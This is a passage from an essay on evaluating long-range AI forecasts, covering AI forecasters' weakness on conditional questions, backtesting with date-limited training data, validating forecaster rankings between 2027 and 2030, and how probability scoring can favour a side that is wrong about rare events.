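Skill at one kind of forecasting question may not carry over to another, even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than at ordinary ones. People may not share this weakness, but forecasting 2040 is a different task from predicting next year's record on a benchmark. It depends on whether firms reorganise around AI, what governments allow and how people react. In the 2026 survey of economists, experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and a benchmark score provides almost no evidence about those effects.

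AI forecasters might eventually shorten the wait to score long-range forecasts. Startups can give their systems only the information available at some past date, ask for a forecast and check it immediately. In principle, a model trained only on text from before 2010 could make a 15-year forecast for 2025 that could be scored the same day. But today's models have been trained on text about what happened, and a model trained only on old text might be much less capable. The test would still be a rare chance to see whether methods that work over one year also work over fifteen.

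More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, so the Institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about the longer run. A good check for LEAP would be to rank panelists by the accuracy of their 2027 forecasts and see whether the ranking predicts their accuracy three years later, in 2030, separately for benchmarks and for real-world outcomes such as taxis and jobs. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold over thirteen years.

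One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will get the better (lower) score, 0.83 against 0.98. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by less than 0.01. Even if the experts are right that the chance is 9%, the superforecasters have a 91% chance of getting the better score. A side whose case depends on an unlikely event can therefore be right about the odds and still score worse on most questions for years, and only a large number of such questions would show that it was right.
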